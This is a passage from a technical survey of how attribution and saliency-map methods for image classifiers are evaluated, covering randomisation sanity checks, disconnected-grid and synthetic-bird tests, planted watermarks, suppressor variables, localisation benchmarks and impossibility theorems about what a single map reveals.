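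Even a single layer of random filters can produce outlines. Adebayo and colleagues show that in such a network the slope at a pixel depends only on which of the filter positions around it are active. The pattern of active positions is the same across an even surface, so the slopes are too. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no classifier, produced pictures that closely resembled some of the maps.

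The shuffled labels gave similar results. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation maps changed too, but still gave positive attributions to most of the digit, so someone looking at one could easily believe the network had learned to recognize digits.

### What a pass or a failure means

An explainer can work perfectly and still produce the same map for a trained and an untrained network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. The trained network's map should highlight the digit, and the untrained network's map may highlight it too because there is nothing else to respond to.

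They therefore designed tasks for which the correct map should differ from an untrained network's. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which pictures were incomplete. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. A ResNet-18 trained on these pairs reached an accuracy of about 77%. Guided Backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for an untrained one. The plain gradient also passed.

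This shows that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. But the evidence consists of example maps that Yona and Greenfeld compared by eye, and it does not make the method safe to use on ordinary photographs. Someone debugging a bird classifier would still get a map showing a convincing bird from a network with random weights.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) started from two tests that gave conflicting results. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly on the randomisation test, but they clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients when the researchers blurred the highest-ranked regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the fall in the score.

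Noise accounts for part of the conflict. An explainer appears to do better when the SSIM between its maps before and after randomisation is lower. Two maps of unrelated random numbers have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is also close to zero. Binder and colleagues prove that such noise achieves practically the best possible score. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which gives them an unfair advantage.

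Randomising from the top also leaves much of the classifier intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no random layer above them can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If two equally large groups of units feed a randomised unit, and one group is at least ten times as active as the other, one of the paper's theorems implies that the less active group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. In networks with connections that skip layers, randomising one layer may barely affect the scores, so a faithful map should barely change.

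These arguments explain why a good map may change only partly while the lower layers are intact, but not why Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed the same once every layer was random. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the map. They advise using the test only as a yes/no check, not to rank explainers by how much their maps change.

Passing the test shows that the map depends on the weights, but not that it depends on them in the right way. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator would pass easily, even though its maps would be worthless.

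### Grids in which some cells cannot count

A stricter test ensures that part of a picture cannot affect the classifier's score. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) starts from an existing test that puts four photographs in a two-by-two grid and produces a map for the class of one of them. The result is the share of positive attributions that falls in that photograph's cell, which would be 25% for a map that favoured no cell.

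A classifier processes the entire grid, which complicates the test. If two cells show similar breeds of dog, the second dog may raise the score for the first one's breed, and a faithful map should attribute part of the score to it. Rao and colleagues therefore sent each photograph through the network's filters separately and gave each cell its own final layer. The score for the top-left cell then cannot depend on the other cells, so any attribution outside it is an error. They put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells to test whether explainers would mark an object of the right class that has no influence on the score.

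The test used 2,000 maps per method on two CNNs, VGG11 and ResNet-18, made from photographs that the networks had classified with at least 99% confidence. The gradient methods, including Guided Backpropagation, did almost perfectly because the slope for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected cell changes nothing. RISE located the right cell in about half of the pictures, and its maps of the rest were noisy. Grad-CAM marked both copies of the repeated class.

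Grad-CAM makes this mistake because it averages gradients over positions. Suppose a channel that responds to butterflies has activation 1 in each of two cells that contain a butterfly. The score depends only on the first cell, so the gradients are 1 and 0. Grad-CAM averages them to 0.5 and multiplies both activations by this weight, which gives each cell 0.5 instead of the correct values, 1 and 0. Layer-CAM, which does not do this averaging, did not have this problem.

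Grad-CAM therefore passes the randomisation test and fails this one, while Guided Backpropagation does the reverse. These results are compatible because a map can depend on the learned weights and still highlight a pixel that has no influence. A map can also leave such pixels blank without revealing much about the pixels that do have influence.

Rao and colleagues also made the comparison with Grad-CAM fairer by applying integrated gradients to the same late layer instead of the pixels. On the ordinary grids, integrated gradients then located the right cell about as well as Grad-CAM, so part of Grad-CAM's usual advantage disappeared.

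Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, report similar patterns on deeper CNNs. LRP could outperform every other method there, but only with carefully chosen rules, and the best rules depended on the network. They also explain that disconnecting a cell is cleaner than blacking it out because the shape and position of a black patch can still affect the score. However, the test cannot check how attributions are distributed within the right cell, so a map that highlights the background behind the butterfly would do as well as one that highlights its wings.

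### Birds with removable parts

Computer-generated pictures let researchers test individual parts of an object. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. These make 2,592 possible birds, and they chose 50 at random as species. They rendered 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures with varying backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds.

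To remove a beak, the program renders the same scene without it, which leaves no hole in the image to fill. The training pictures also include birds with missing parts, so a beakless bird resembles what the classifier was trained on, unlike a photograph with a black square in it. If several species share the remaining parts, the network learns to treat all of them as equally valid answers.

The main test of faithfulness removes one part at a time and records how far the classifier's score falls. It then adds up the attributions inside each part and checks whether removing parts with larger totals lowers the score more. Other tests keep or remove all the parts that a map marks as important and check whether the classifier's answer changes. Hesse and colleagues applied the tests to 24 combinations of classifiers and explainers, including some classifiers built to explain themselves.

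Removing one part at a time has the same weakness as hiding one wheel, because the remaining parts may still be enough to identify the object. There are 54 combinations of tail and wings for 50 species, so if the combinations were assigned at random, those two parts alone would identify about 40% of the species. Removing the beak from one of these birds may not lower the score much, even if the classifier uses beaks. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes a simplified classifier that processes each part separately, which real classifiers may not do. Their "ground truth" therefore measures exactly what happens when one part is removed.

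A network trained on cartoon birds is also a different network from the one whose maps someone wants to use. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses fully synthetic settings, which it compares to a laboratory for examining explainers before deployment. It acknowledges that these settings may appear primitive next to real networks and data.

*Do Explanations Explain?* (Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to test maps on the trained classifier itself, without retraining it. A search program starts with a picture of random noise and designs one patch that raises the score for, say, "bicycle", and another that raises the score for "heron". It adjusts the heron patch until adding or removing it has practically no effect on the bicycle score, with or without the bicycle patch. A map for "bicycle" should then assign no importance to the heron patch. However, the test pictures are just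 two strange patches on a field of noise, so an explainer that handles them correctly could still fail on photographs.

### Planted marks

Another way to know what a classifier uses is to make every other clue useless. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) took photographs of two similar bird species and relabelled each one positive or negative at random, so the birds gave no information about the labels. They then added a mark, such as a watermark, to every photograph with a positive label. A classifier that ignored the mark would be right about half the time, so one with an accuracy of 95% must be using it.

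The random labels are essential. In an earlier dataset, the background always matched the animal, and the designers assumed that a correct map would highlight the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those pictures could also reach high accuracy from the animal alone, so a map that highlighted the animal might have been right.

One study trained 100 ResNet-34 networks on images with five kinds of mark: a watermark, blur, noise, a hue shift and a brightness change. Seventy percent of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and for those networks practically all of the attribution should fall in the region that the mark can alter. None of the five explainers tested (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. A uniform map would place 40%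 there, so SHAP was clearly better than chance, but nearly a third of its attribution was in the wrong place.

The methods often failed to show when a network relied on a watermark's absence. A network can recognise the negative class by finding nothing in the corner where the watermark would be, and a correct map would highlight that empty corner. LIME and similar methods can hide a watermark but cannot easily add one, so someone reading their maps may misunderstand why the network gave a negative answer.

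Zhou and colleagues also kept some of the original labels, so that the birds again helped predict the label. If a fraction r of the labels is original, a classifier that sees only the bird has an accuracy of at most r. A perfect classifier's accuracy rises from 0.5 with nothing visible to 1 with everything visible, and the Shapley formula gives the mark at least a fraction 1.5 − r of this gain. With 80% original labels, that is 70%. SHAP's attributions followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other marks. The comparison is slightly unfair to SHAP, because the bound divides up accuracy over many pictures, while SHAP divides up the classifier's score on a single picture.

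Some attribution outside the altered region may also be correct. A classifier can recognise a watermark without looking at the rest of the photograph, but it may need the rest for comparison to tell whether a region is unusually bright. It would then be using parts of the photograph that have no connection with the label.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before anyone relies on a map, developers train a classifier that must use a known feature and check whether their explainer finds it. If it doesn't, that is a good reason to choose another explainer. If it does, it may still miss other kinds of features. For example, finding a watermark does not show that the explainer can find blur.

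### Features that help without indicating the class

Statisticians call a feature a *suppressor variable* if it improves predictions although it has no statistical association with the class on its own. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a set of test images for explainers, gives the example of background areas that show the general lighting. Suppose a spot's brightness x₁ is the lesion signal plus the lighting, and the background's brightness x₂ is the lighting alone. A classifier can recover the lesion signal exactly as

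score = x₁ − x₂.

In a scan with a lesion signal of 1 and lighting of 3, x₁ is 4, x₂ is 3 and the score is 1. The gradient assigns 1 to the spot and −1 to the background. Integrated gradients with a black baseline assigns 4 to the spot and −3 to the background. Both maps show a large contribution from the background, although a bright background is just as common in healthy scans as in diseased ones.

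The background's attribution can be arbitrarily large. If the background reflects only a tenth of the light, the classifier has to use x₁ − 10x₂, and the background's slope becomes ten times the spot's. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a two-feature problem of this kind. According to *XAI-TRIS*, its result shows that many popular methods can give suppressors arbitrarily high importance. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists gradient-based methods and LRP among those affected, because on a linear classifier their attributions reduce to the weights. In an experiment with linear data, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular methods did poorly.

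Whether these are failures depends on what a map is for. In the papers on suppressors, a feature counts as important only if it is associated with the class, so the background should get no importance. But the classifier subtracts the background, and blacking it out would change the score from 1 to 4, so a map that left it blank would be unfaithful to the classifier. The maps in this example describe the classifier correctly, but it would be a mistake to infer from them that a dark background is a sign of disease.

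Unlike a suppressor, a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of one class is associated with that class, so a classifier can use it as a shortcut. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* warns that explainers do not distinguish such shortcuts from suppressors. A developer who sees the background highlighted may therefore mistake a suppressor for a shortcut and remove a correction that makes the classifier more accurate.

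### Signals that nobody suspects

In the tests with planted marks, the experimenter knows where to look. Developers often hope a map will also reveal a clue they had not thought of, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran this kind of check on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a signal, which was a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background, to the training pictures of one class. To confirm that a classifier relied on the signal, they added it to pictures that the classifier had assigned to other classes. They counted the classifier as reliant if more than 85% of its answers switched to the marked class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched whichever signal they added.

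They then compared maps from four gradient-based methods in three situations:

- *The user suspects the signal.* The researchers explained a reliant classifier's answers on pictures that contained the signal. The maps could reveal tags and stripes, but did less well with blur.
- *The user does not suspect it.* They compared the maps of reliant and normal classifiers on pictures without the signal. The differences were not clear enough to expose the reliant classifier.
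- *There is nothing to find.* They explained a normal classifier's answers on pictures that contained the signal. The maps could still highlight it, which would be a false alarm.

The maps may have been faithful even though they failed to reveal unsuspected signals. On an X-ray without a tag, a classifier may decide by the shape of the bones, and a correct map would then highlight the bones. A local explanation can reveal reliance on a tag only for an image in which the tag, or its absence, affects the score. The false alarms are more worrying, because a developer who sees a highlighted tag cannot conclude from the map alone that the classifier uses it. The developer can check by removing the tag and running the classifier again.

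The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some participants saw only its predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, a list of influential training pictures, or the results of TCAV, which measures how strongly a classifier responds to a concept the user names. Without a warning about spurious signals, none of these explanations helped participants detect the problem. With a warning, TCAV helped only when the signal was visible, and SmoothGrad maps and the influential pictures still did not help.

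*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, stating in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explainer on this task. Even an explainer with a good score would present a practical problem, because an experimenter can train a clean classifier and a faulty one and compare their explanations, but a hospital usually has only one classifier and does not know whether it is faulty.

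### Boxes and outlines drawn by people

Many studies measure localisation by comparing the map with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object, without planting a known feature in the image. The drawing shows where the object is, but not which parts of the image the classifier used.

Suppose a classifier detects arthritis by the hospital tag alone. A map that correctly highlights the tag would score worse against a doctor's outline of the knee joint than an unfaithful map that highlights the joint. Khakzar and colleagues point out that a classifier is not guaranteed to use the same features as people do. Localisation tests faithfulness only if the classifier can't have used the other regions, as when the cells are disconnected in the grid test.

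Medical researchers often use this kind of test because doctors care where a disease is. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues introduced CheXlocalize, a benchmark of chest X-rays with radiologists' outlines of findings. They reported that saliency maps located the findings less well than radiologists did. A later study, *MedicalPatchNet*, trained classifiers on 223,414 X-rays with labels for 14 classes but no outlines, then used CheXlocalize to measure how often a map's highest point fell inside the outline and how much the map and the outline overlapped.

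*MedicalPatchNet* compares maps from its own classifier, which processes an X-ray patch by patch, with Grad-CAM and similar maps from a standard network. Because the two sets of maps describe different classifiers, a better localisation score could mean that the maps are more accurate or that the classifier relies more on the diseased area, and the score does not show which.

A study of brain tumours shows that localisation can improve without a clear gain in faithfulness. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 to recognise three types of tumour, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They trained one version normally and another with an added reward for consistent maps, meaning that flipping or cropping a scan should flip or crop its Grad-CAM map in the same way.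 This training does not use the radiologists' outlines of the tumours.

| Measure | Normal training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Highest point of the map inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the map's total inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion score (high is good) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (low is good) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Effect of removing whole regions in ranked order (high is good) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

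Both measures of localisation improved. Of the three measures of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one did not change. The insertion and deletion scores both rose by 0.05, as we would expect if the second classifier stayed more confident on partly erased scans. In that case, neither change is evidence about the maps. The changes are also no larger than the variation between the five groups of patients the researchers tested the classifiers on.

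For pituitary tumours, both classifiers were right more than 94% of the time, yet the highest point of the map fell inside the tumour in only 7% of scans after normal training and 13% after consistency training. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the type of tumour in this dataset can be predicted from information outside the tumour, including the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice. The classifier may have used such clues, and the heat outside the tumour may be correct rather than an error by Grad-CAM. If so, training that moves the heat into the outline without changing what the classifier uses would raise the maps' localisation scores while making them less faithful.

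## What a single map allows one to conclude about the classifier

Even an attribution map that is computed exactly is a short summary of a complicated function, and many different classifiers can share it. A reader can safely conclude only what is true of all of them. In the two-wheel example, a classifier that needs one wheel and a classifier that needs both have the same Shapley values. Theorems published since 2022 show that the same ambiguity affects conclusions people often draw from maps.

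### Classifiers that share a map

The simplest case has a single feature x, such as the brightness of one region. The baseline has x = 0 and the picture has x = 1. One classifier returns the score f(x) = x. Another returns a score g(x) that rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls steadily to 1 at x = 1.

Both scores are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the picture. Because x is the only feature, every method that satisfies completeness must attribute the whole difference of 1 to it for both classifiers. But the slope at the picture is 1 for f and −2 for g. Darkening the region to x = 0.9 lowers f's score to 0.9 and raises g's to 1.2. Someone who takes a positive attribution to mean that more brightness raises the score would therefore be wrong about g, though right about f.

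An attribution of 0 can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a third classifier's score falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0.8 at x = 0.8, then climbs back to 1 at x = 1. The score is 1 at both the baseline and the picture, so x gets an attribution of 0. Yet darkening the region to 0.9 lowers the score to 0.9, as it does for f.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such pairs exist for practically any behaviour a user might want to test near the picture. It mentions researchers studying clinical trials who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the result. The third classifier shows why that inference can fail.

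Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- *Completeness*: as before, except that an average score replaces the baseline score if the baseline is a set of pictures.
- *Linearity*: if the score is a sum of functions that each use one feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole score.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The theorem treats reading a map as a statistical test. The user has two hypotheses about how the score responds to one feature within some distance of the picture, for example, that the score rises with brightness and that it falls. The user sees only the map and uses a rule, possibly a random one, to decide whether to reject the first hypothesis.

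*Specificity* is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true. *Sensitivity*, in its statistical meaning, is the probability that the user rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true. Both are worst cases, taken over all the classifiers that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who ignores the map and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, which reaches this limit, so no rule for reading the map can guarantee a better result.

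The classifiers f and g show why. Suppose the user's rule rejects "rises" with probability r after seeing an attribution of 1. The user is then right about f with probability 1 − r and about g with probability r. These probabilities add up to 1, so the worst-case probabilities over all classifiers add up to at most 1.

The proof builds such a pair for other behaviours by fixing the score near the picture and changing it farther away until the score at the baseline produces the desired attribution. This requires that the baseline lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood where the score is fixed, and that the possible classifiers include every function made of a few linear pieces. Large enough neural networks with ReLU units can represent such functions.

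The gradient does distinguish f from g, because it is the slope at the picture. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, prove that, for differentiable classifiers, any method whose signs correctly show the effect of small changes must give the same signs as the gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. How small depends on the classifier, because a score can have a slope of 0 at the picture and still curve so sharply that it changes a lot within any distance fixed in advance.

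### Asking the classifier directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the classifier on enough altered pictures to answer it. Suppose a user wants to know whether the score changes by at least ε when one feature varies over a range of width δ. The user tries n random values in that range and concludes that the feature matters if the score ever changes. This test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

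1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where L is the most that the score can change per unit of change in the feature. The formula needs L because a score that could jump up and down instantly might change only between the values the user tried.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each run has a 40% chance of detecting the change, so five runs detect it 92% of the time. If L is 100, the chance per run drops to 0.4%, and detecting the change 90% of the time takes about 575 runs. Someone who doesn't know L cannot say how many runs are enough.

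The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For a watermark of 10 pixels and L = 1, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity of over 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs. At the same rate of growth, 20 pixels would need about 200 million. Most of these runs are needed in case the score responds only to some unusual combination of pixel values. Testing whether removing the watermark changes the answer takes only one run, but the result depends on what replaces the watermark.

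### Whether an explanation rules anything out

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) measures how far an explanation narrows down the set of possible classifiers, rather than testing one conclusion at a time. It starts with a set F of functions that includes the classifier and represents what the user already knows, for instance that the classifier is a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions about single features).

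Learning the score on the picture leaves the functions in F that give the same score. Call this set F_predict. Learning the explanation as well leaves the functions that also have the same explanation, a set called F_explain. The explanation is *non-trivial* if it rules out at least one function. It is *informative* if

Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict).

Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how flexible a set of functions is:

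Rₙ(F) = E[max (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ)].

Here x₁ to xₙ are random inputs, each σᵢ is a random label of +1 or −1, and the maximum is over the functions f in F. If scores lie between −1 and 1, a set of functions that can match any labels has a complexity of 1, while a single function has a complexity of 0.

Suppose a user knows that the bicycle classifier is either min(1, a + b), which needs one wheel, or a times b, which needs both. Both give the photograph a score of 1, so both are in F_predict. The Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5 for either classifier, so they rule out neither and are trivial. The slopes are 0 for the first and 1 for the second, so they identify the classifier and reduce the complexity to 0. A user who thought the classifier could be any differentiable function would learn much less from the same slopes.

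Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for several types of explanation:

| Explanation | Not informative if the classifier could be | Informative if the classifier could be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | A function whose slopes are limited in size and change only gradually |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
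| A region in which most inputs get the same class | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
| A region in which all inputs get the same class | – | A decision tree of any depth |
| Some input that gets another class | Any differentiable function, or a decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
| The nearest input that gets another class | – | Any differentiable function, or a decision tree of any depth |

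The proof for gradients starts with any differentiable function that matches the random labels and has the right score at the picture. It changes this function only within a tiny distance of the picture, so that the function also has the required gradient there and its scores on the labelled inputs stay the same. Functions with the required gradient can therefore match random labels as well as they could without that requirement. The same change can be made near each of many pictures, so collecting more gradients does not help.

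SHAP values depend on the classifier's behaviour over a much wider area, so their failure is less obvious. They fail even for sums of deep trees that each use one feature. For these models, SHAP correctly reports how much each feature's tree contributes compared with its average, but the values don't restrict how the trees treat other inputs enough to reduce the complexity.

Another of their examples has two features that are always equal in real data, much as two neighbouring pixels might be nearly equal. The usual version of SHAP also runs the classifier on inputs in which the two features differ. Changing the scores on those impossible inputs can produce any desired SHAP values without changing any scores on real data. The heron with legs and no beak poses the same problem, which is likely to be common for photographs because they make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels.

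Gradients become informative again if there is a limit β on how fast the classifier's slopes can change. Limiting only the size of the slopes isn't enough, because they could still change abruptly just beyond the picture. With the limit β, the score at distance t from the picture can differ from a straight-line prediction by at most βt²/2. At t = 0.1, the prediction is accurate to within 0.01 if β is 2, but could be off by 1, the entire range of a probability, if β is 200. Gradients count as informative in both cases, because the definition requires only that the complexity falls by some amount, however small. Günther and colleagues leave measuring the amount to future work.

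The other solution is to give the explanation a guarantee, which an ordinary heat map lacks. For any function with limited slopes, a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a radius within which the gradient is guaranteed to change only gradually. A region in which every input gets the same class is informative for any classifier. Sufficient pixel sets offer a similar guarantee, because they fix the class while the other pixels vary within a stated range.

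Günther and colleagues set up their framework for tabular data. They note that the mathematics also applies to images, but do not study what it implies for them. Under their definition, a true statement about one decision counts as informative only if it limits what the classifier can do with other inputs. They defend this standard by pointing out that explainers themselves examine the classifier's behaviour on other inputs. The standard is reasonable for someone who wants to predict or audit a classifier, but less clearly right for someone who only wants to know what happened when a grey square covered the saddle.

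### Carrying a conclusion over to other pictures

If a classifier labels a picture "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra", a reader will expect other pictures with zebras to get the same label. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, turn this expectation into two measures. Let f(x) be the class of picture x, e(x) its explanation, and x′ another picture drawn at random:

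Consistency = P(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x))

Sufficiency = P(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′).

This sufficiency differs from the sufficiency measured by tests that remove pixels. Suppose 100 pictures contain a zebra. The classifier labels 60 of them "savannah", with the explanation "contains a zebra". The other 40 have the explanation "contains a fence", and the classifier labels 10 of these "savannah" and 30 "zoo". The zebra explanation has a consistency of 60/60 = 1 but a sufficiency of 70/100 = 0.7. Someone who knew only that a new picture contained a zebra could not be certain that the classifier would label it "savannah".

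It is hard to say when an attribution map for one picture applies to another, because a map that highlights the front wheel in one photograph doesn't specify how similar the next wheel has to be. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore analyse only the consistency of such methods. They show that SHAP is perfectly consistent. Its values add up to the score minus a constant, so two pictures with the same values must have the same score. LIME and the plain gradient don't guarantee this.

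With 1,000 classes, even this guarantee requires a map for every class, because a "bicycle" probability of 0.4 can be the highest in one picture and the second highest in another. Perfect consistency also isn't much help to the reader of a map, since it means that the map is enough to work out the classifier's answer, which the reader already has.

One would have to estimate an unfamiliar explainer's consistency from examples, which requires explanations that recur. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if every explanation is unique, no finite sample is enough to distinguish an explainer with a consistency of 1 from one with a consistency of 0.5. In their experiments on tabular data, the estimates for exact SHAP values were between 0 and 0.03, although the true consistency is 1. Treating similar values as the same raised the estimate for one set of census records from 0.02 to as much as 0.95,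 but the best way to group values varied by dataset.

This would be much harder with image maps. A map with a number for each of 50,000 pixels will almost never occur twice. Even an explanation that names only the top five patches of a 7 × 7 grid has about 1.9 million possible values, and the sample size that Dasgupta and colleagues prove sufficient grows with the number of possible values.

### Checking explanations from the outside

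The owner of a classifier can test a map by running the classifier on edited pictures, but a patient or regulator may have only a list of pictures with the classifier's answers and explanations. Providers can also deliberately alter maps, so outsiders have good reason to check them.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies what an auditor could learn from such a list. It treats a local explanation as a region around the picture and a simple classifier that should imitate the real one there. For a gradient, the region is a small ball and the simple classifier is linear. The *local loss* is the share of inputs in the region on which the two classifiers disagree. The auditor wants to estimate how often this loss exceeds an acceptable level.

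To check a company's explanations, an auditor needs several pictures in the same region. If each region contains only its own picture, the company could invent every explanation and the auditor would find no contradiction. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the auditor needs more data as the regions get smaller, and that auditing is feasible if the regions are reasonably large.

In data with many features, the regions tend to be tiny. If inputs are spread evenly and each region covers half the range of every feature, a region contains about one input in 1,000 with 10 features, and about one in 10¹⁵ with 50. Photographs aren't spread evenly, so these figures don't apply to them directly, but an auditor would rarely find two independently taken photographs that differ only slightly in every pixel.

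Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users could never audit explanations in this way and that an auditor needs more access to the classifier. Their results concern classifiers with two classes, and the lower bounds also hold for more classes. The results don't cover SHAP, because it is unclear what region a SHAP explanation describes. They also don't apply to a hospital that can run the classifier on pictures of its choice.

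### Near-identical pictures and equally good classifiers

A map can change sharply between two pictures that look the same. Potyka and colleagues argue that a faithful map should change abruptly wherever the classifier does, although many researchers have treated such changes as a fault of the gradient. Suppose that, in the classifier that needs only one wheel, the front wheel's visibility is 0.5 and the rear wheel's rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The score rises only from 0.99 to 1, but the slope for each wheel drops from 1 to 0. Both maps are correct, but a conclusion drawn from one frame of a video may not hold in the next.

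Equally accurate classifiers can have different maps. If every bicycle photograph in a dataset shows both wheels, one training run may produce a network that relies on the front wheel, while another may produce one that relies on the rear wheel.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim that unstable rankings are therefore unavoidable when features are correlated. They prove that no ranking of features can have all of these properties:

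- *Faithful*: it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- *Stable*: it is the same for every model.
- *Complete*: it decides the order of every pair, which has nothing to do with attributions adding up.

The proof assumes that, of two correlated features, the first has the higher attribution in one model and the second has it in another. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore unfaithful to one of the models.

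The proof is valid, but its result depends mostly on how it defines stability. People usually call an explanation stable if retraining leads to a similar one. Here, stability means using one ranking for models that rank the features differently. An explanation of one classifier's decision can do without this property, since the map has to be faithful only to the classifier that made the decision.

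It is also uncertain how far the assumption holds for images. Caraker and colleagues argue that one can swap two interchangeable features inside a model without making it less accurate. This is plausible for two similar columns in a table. But a CNN applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so swapping two arbitrary pixels would generally not give another CNN of the same design. Two wheels are a more convincing example of interchangeable features than two pixels. A proof-checking program verified the theorem, but this does not show that trained image classifiers satisfy the assumption. Caraker and colleagues describe one extension to neural networks as conjectural.

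Their theorem concerns a feature's average importance over a dataset. They argue informally that rankings for single inputs must be at least as unstable on average, but this doesn't follow. Suppose every trained model relies mainly on the beak in the same half of all bird photographs and on the wings in the other half. The average importance of the two features is nearly equal, so retraining can easily reverse their order, while the ranking for each photograph stays the same.

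Caraker and colleagues report unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, so someone who reads a map as a fact about bicycles, rather than about one classifier, may get a different answer after retraining. They propose averaging the attributions of many models, typically at least 25, and reporting ties where the models disagree. The result describes what models of this kind tend to learn, which may differ from what the model that made the decision learned.

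### Whether the theorems describe trained networks

One can object that we learn little about real classifiers from worst-case theorems. A proof can use any function for which the user's conclusion is wrong, whereas a trained network has been fitted to millions of photographs. A network that recognises bicycles may never behave like g, and a rule for reading maps could fail on unusual functions but work on nearly every network people use.

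The first of Bilodeau and colleagues' two replies is a calculation for random curves of the form axⁿ − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution and the input is x = 1. They state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. For n = 2 and a baseline equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8, the attribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. The signs therefore disagree when a is between 0.5 and about 2.78, which happens about 31% of the time.

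However, the result depends on the baseline. With a single baseline of 0.9, which also meets the proposition's condition, the signs differ less than 1% of the time. The proposition therefore seems to need a further condition, such as a baseline that averages 0. The example does support the narrower claim that attributions are a poor guide to behaviour near the picture when the baseline is far away, as a black image usually is.

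The second reply is an experiment with trained CNNs on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The researchers trained ten networks for each dataset, with average accuracies of 99%, 90% and 80%, and explained 20 test pictures. For each picture, they chose ten pixels and varied them one at a time by up to a tenth of their range. They then checked whether the maps could answer two questions:

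- Does making the pixel brighter raise the score more than making it darker?
- Does changing the pixel affect the score more than changing 80% of other features does?

SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than random guessing on either question. SmoothGrad, LIME and the gradient did no better on images, although they sometimes did much better on tabular data.

The gradient's failure is surprising, because for a small enough change the gradient correctly gives the direction in which the score moves. One possible reason is that a single pixel hardly affects a CNN's score, so the correct answers depended on tiny differences. Bilodeau and colleagues report that for smaller changes the computed score sometimes did not move at all. The experiment is good evidence against reading the sign or size of one pixel's attribution as a prediction of what changing that pixel would do. But users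 tend to look at regions rather than single pixels, and the experiment does not show how well a map predicts the effect of changing a whole region, such as a wheel.

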